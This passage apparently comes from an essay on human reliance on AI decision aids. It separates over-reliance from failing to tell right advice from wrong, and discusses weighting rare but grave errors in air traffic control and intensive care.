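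Guo and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI system's help. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations didn't help because they made people over-rely on the system. People did adopt its answers more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this caused very little loss. Most of their loss came from adopting its answers on the wrong questions. Telling them to trust the system less would have helped little if they still couldn't tell which answers to reject.

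In another reanalysed experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was so much better than the participants that their own judgments added almost nothing. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even a rational decision-maker could hardly have done better than copying the system. In a third experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who answered before seeing the advice had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss than people who saw it from the start.

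These benchmarks are hard to estimate. Nearly every case in such an experiment is unique, so a computer that learns the best choice for each case from the results will pick the right answer almost every time. No real person could match that, so the discrimination loss looks too large. Guo and colleagues also ran a check in which they grouped similar cases, and report that it supports their conclusions. Another limitation is that their decision-maker can only pick one of the two answers, whereas a real person might think of a third.

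The distinction also helps interpret *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI system was right on 75% of trials. Different ways of presenting its advice raised "appropriate reliance", the share of trials on which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, from 61.8% to 66.9%. Following the advice every time would have scored 75%. The share rose because people followed the system more often and it was usually right, not because they got better at telling right advice from wrong.

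### When rare errors are grave

So far every error has counted the same, apart from the penalties in the bonus. Equal weighting is hard to accept in medicine or air traffic control, where one error can outweigh thousands of small improvements.

Part of this objection is easy to include in the calculation. In the air traffic control experiment, correct advice prevented about 4.5 errors per 100 decisions and wrong advice added about 1.6. The aid would do more harm than good if the errors it added were more than about 2.8 times as harmful as those it prevented (own calculation). The bonus counted the added errors as five times as harmful, so participants would have earned more by ignoring the aid.

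It is less clear that errors caused by believing the aid should count as more harmful than the controller's own. If two aircraft are on course to conflict and a controller misses it, the danger is the same whether the controller misjudged the speeds or believed a wrong label. Needlessly separating two aircraft is much less serious than letting them collide, so a controller has good reason to weigh missed conflicts more heavily than false alarms, with or without an aid.

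Averages are misleading when an aid's failures fall on the most serious cases. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) gives the example of programs that predict which intensive-care patients will die. These programs may do well on average but fail badly for patients with unusual combinations of illnesses, who may be fewer than 5% of the total. The failures then hardly affect the average, but the predictions can influence whether doctors step up treatment or discuss ending it.

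*Beyond P-Values* proposes using finance's measures of tail risk, which describe the worst outcomes instead of the typical one. In an invented example, one program causes 20 errors among 1,000 patients, each delaying treatment by a day, while another causes a single error that delays it by 20 days. The average delay across all patients is the same, but among the worst-affected 1% it is one day with the first program and two days with the second. A hospital could reasonably prefer the first, or refuse both if any long delay would be fatal.

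Studying only the errors can make a good aid look harmful. In 10,000 decisions, the ideal user with the 99% reliable aid makes about 84 errors, down from 1,100 without it. About 74 of the 84 happen when the aid fails (own calculation). An investigator who studied only those 84 errors would find that the aid had given wrong advice in nearly nine in ten of them, and might recommend removing an aid that prevents more than 1,000 errors.

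Researchers therefore need an unaided baseline to judge the risk of rare, serious errors, just as they do to judge average accuracy. Doctors without the program also misjudge patients with unusual illnesses, and some of those errors will be just as grave. Strickland and colleagues scattered the aid's failures at random over ordinary trials, which can't reveal much about such cases. Researchers would have to pick out the rare, serious cases in advance and compare how doctors handle them with and without the program.
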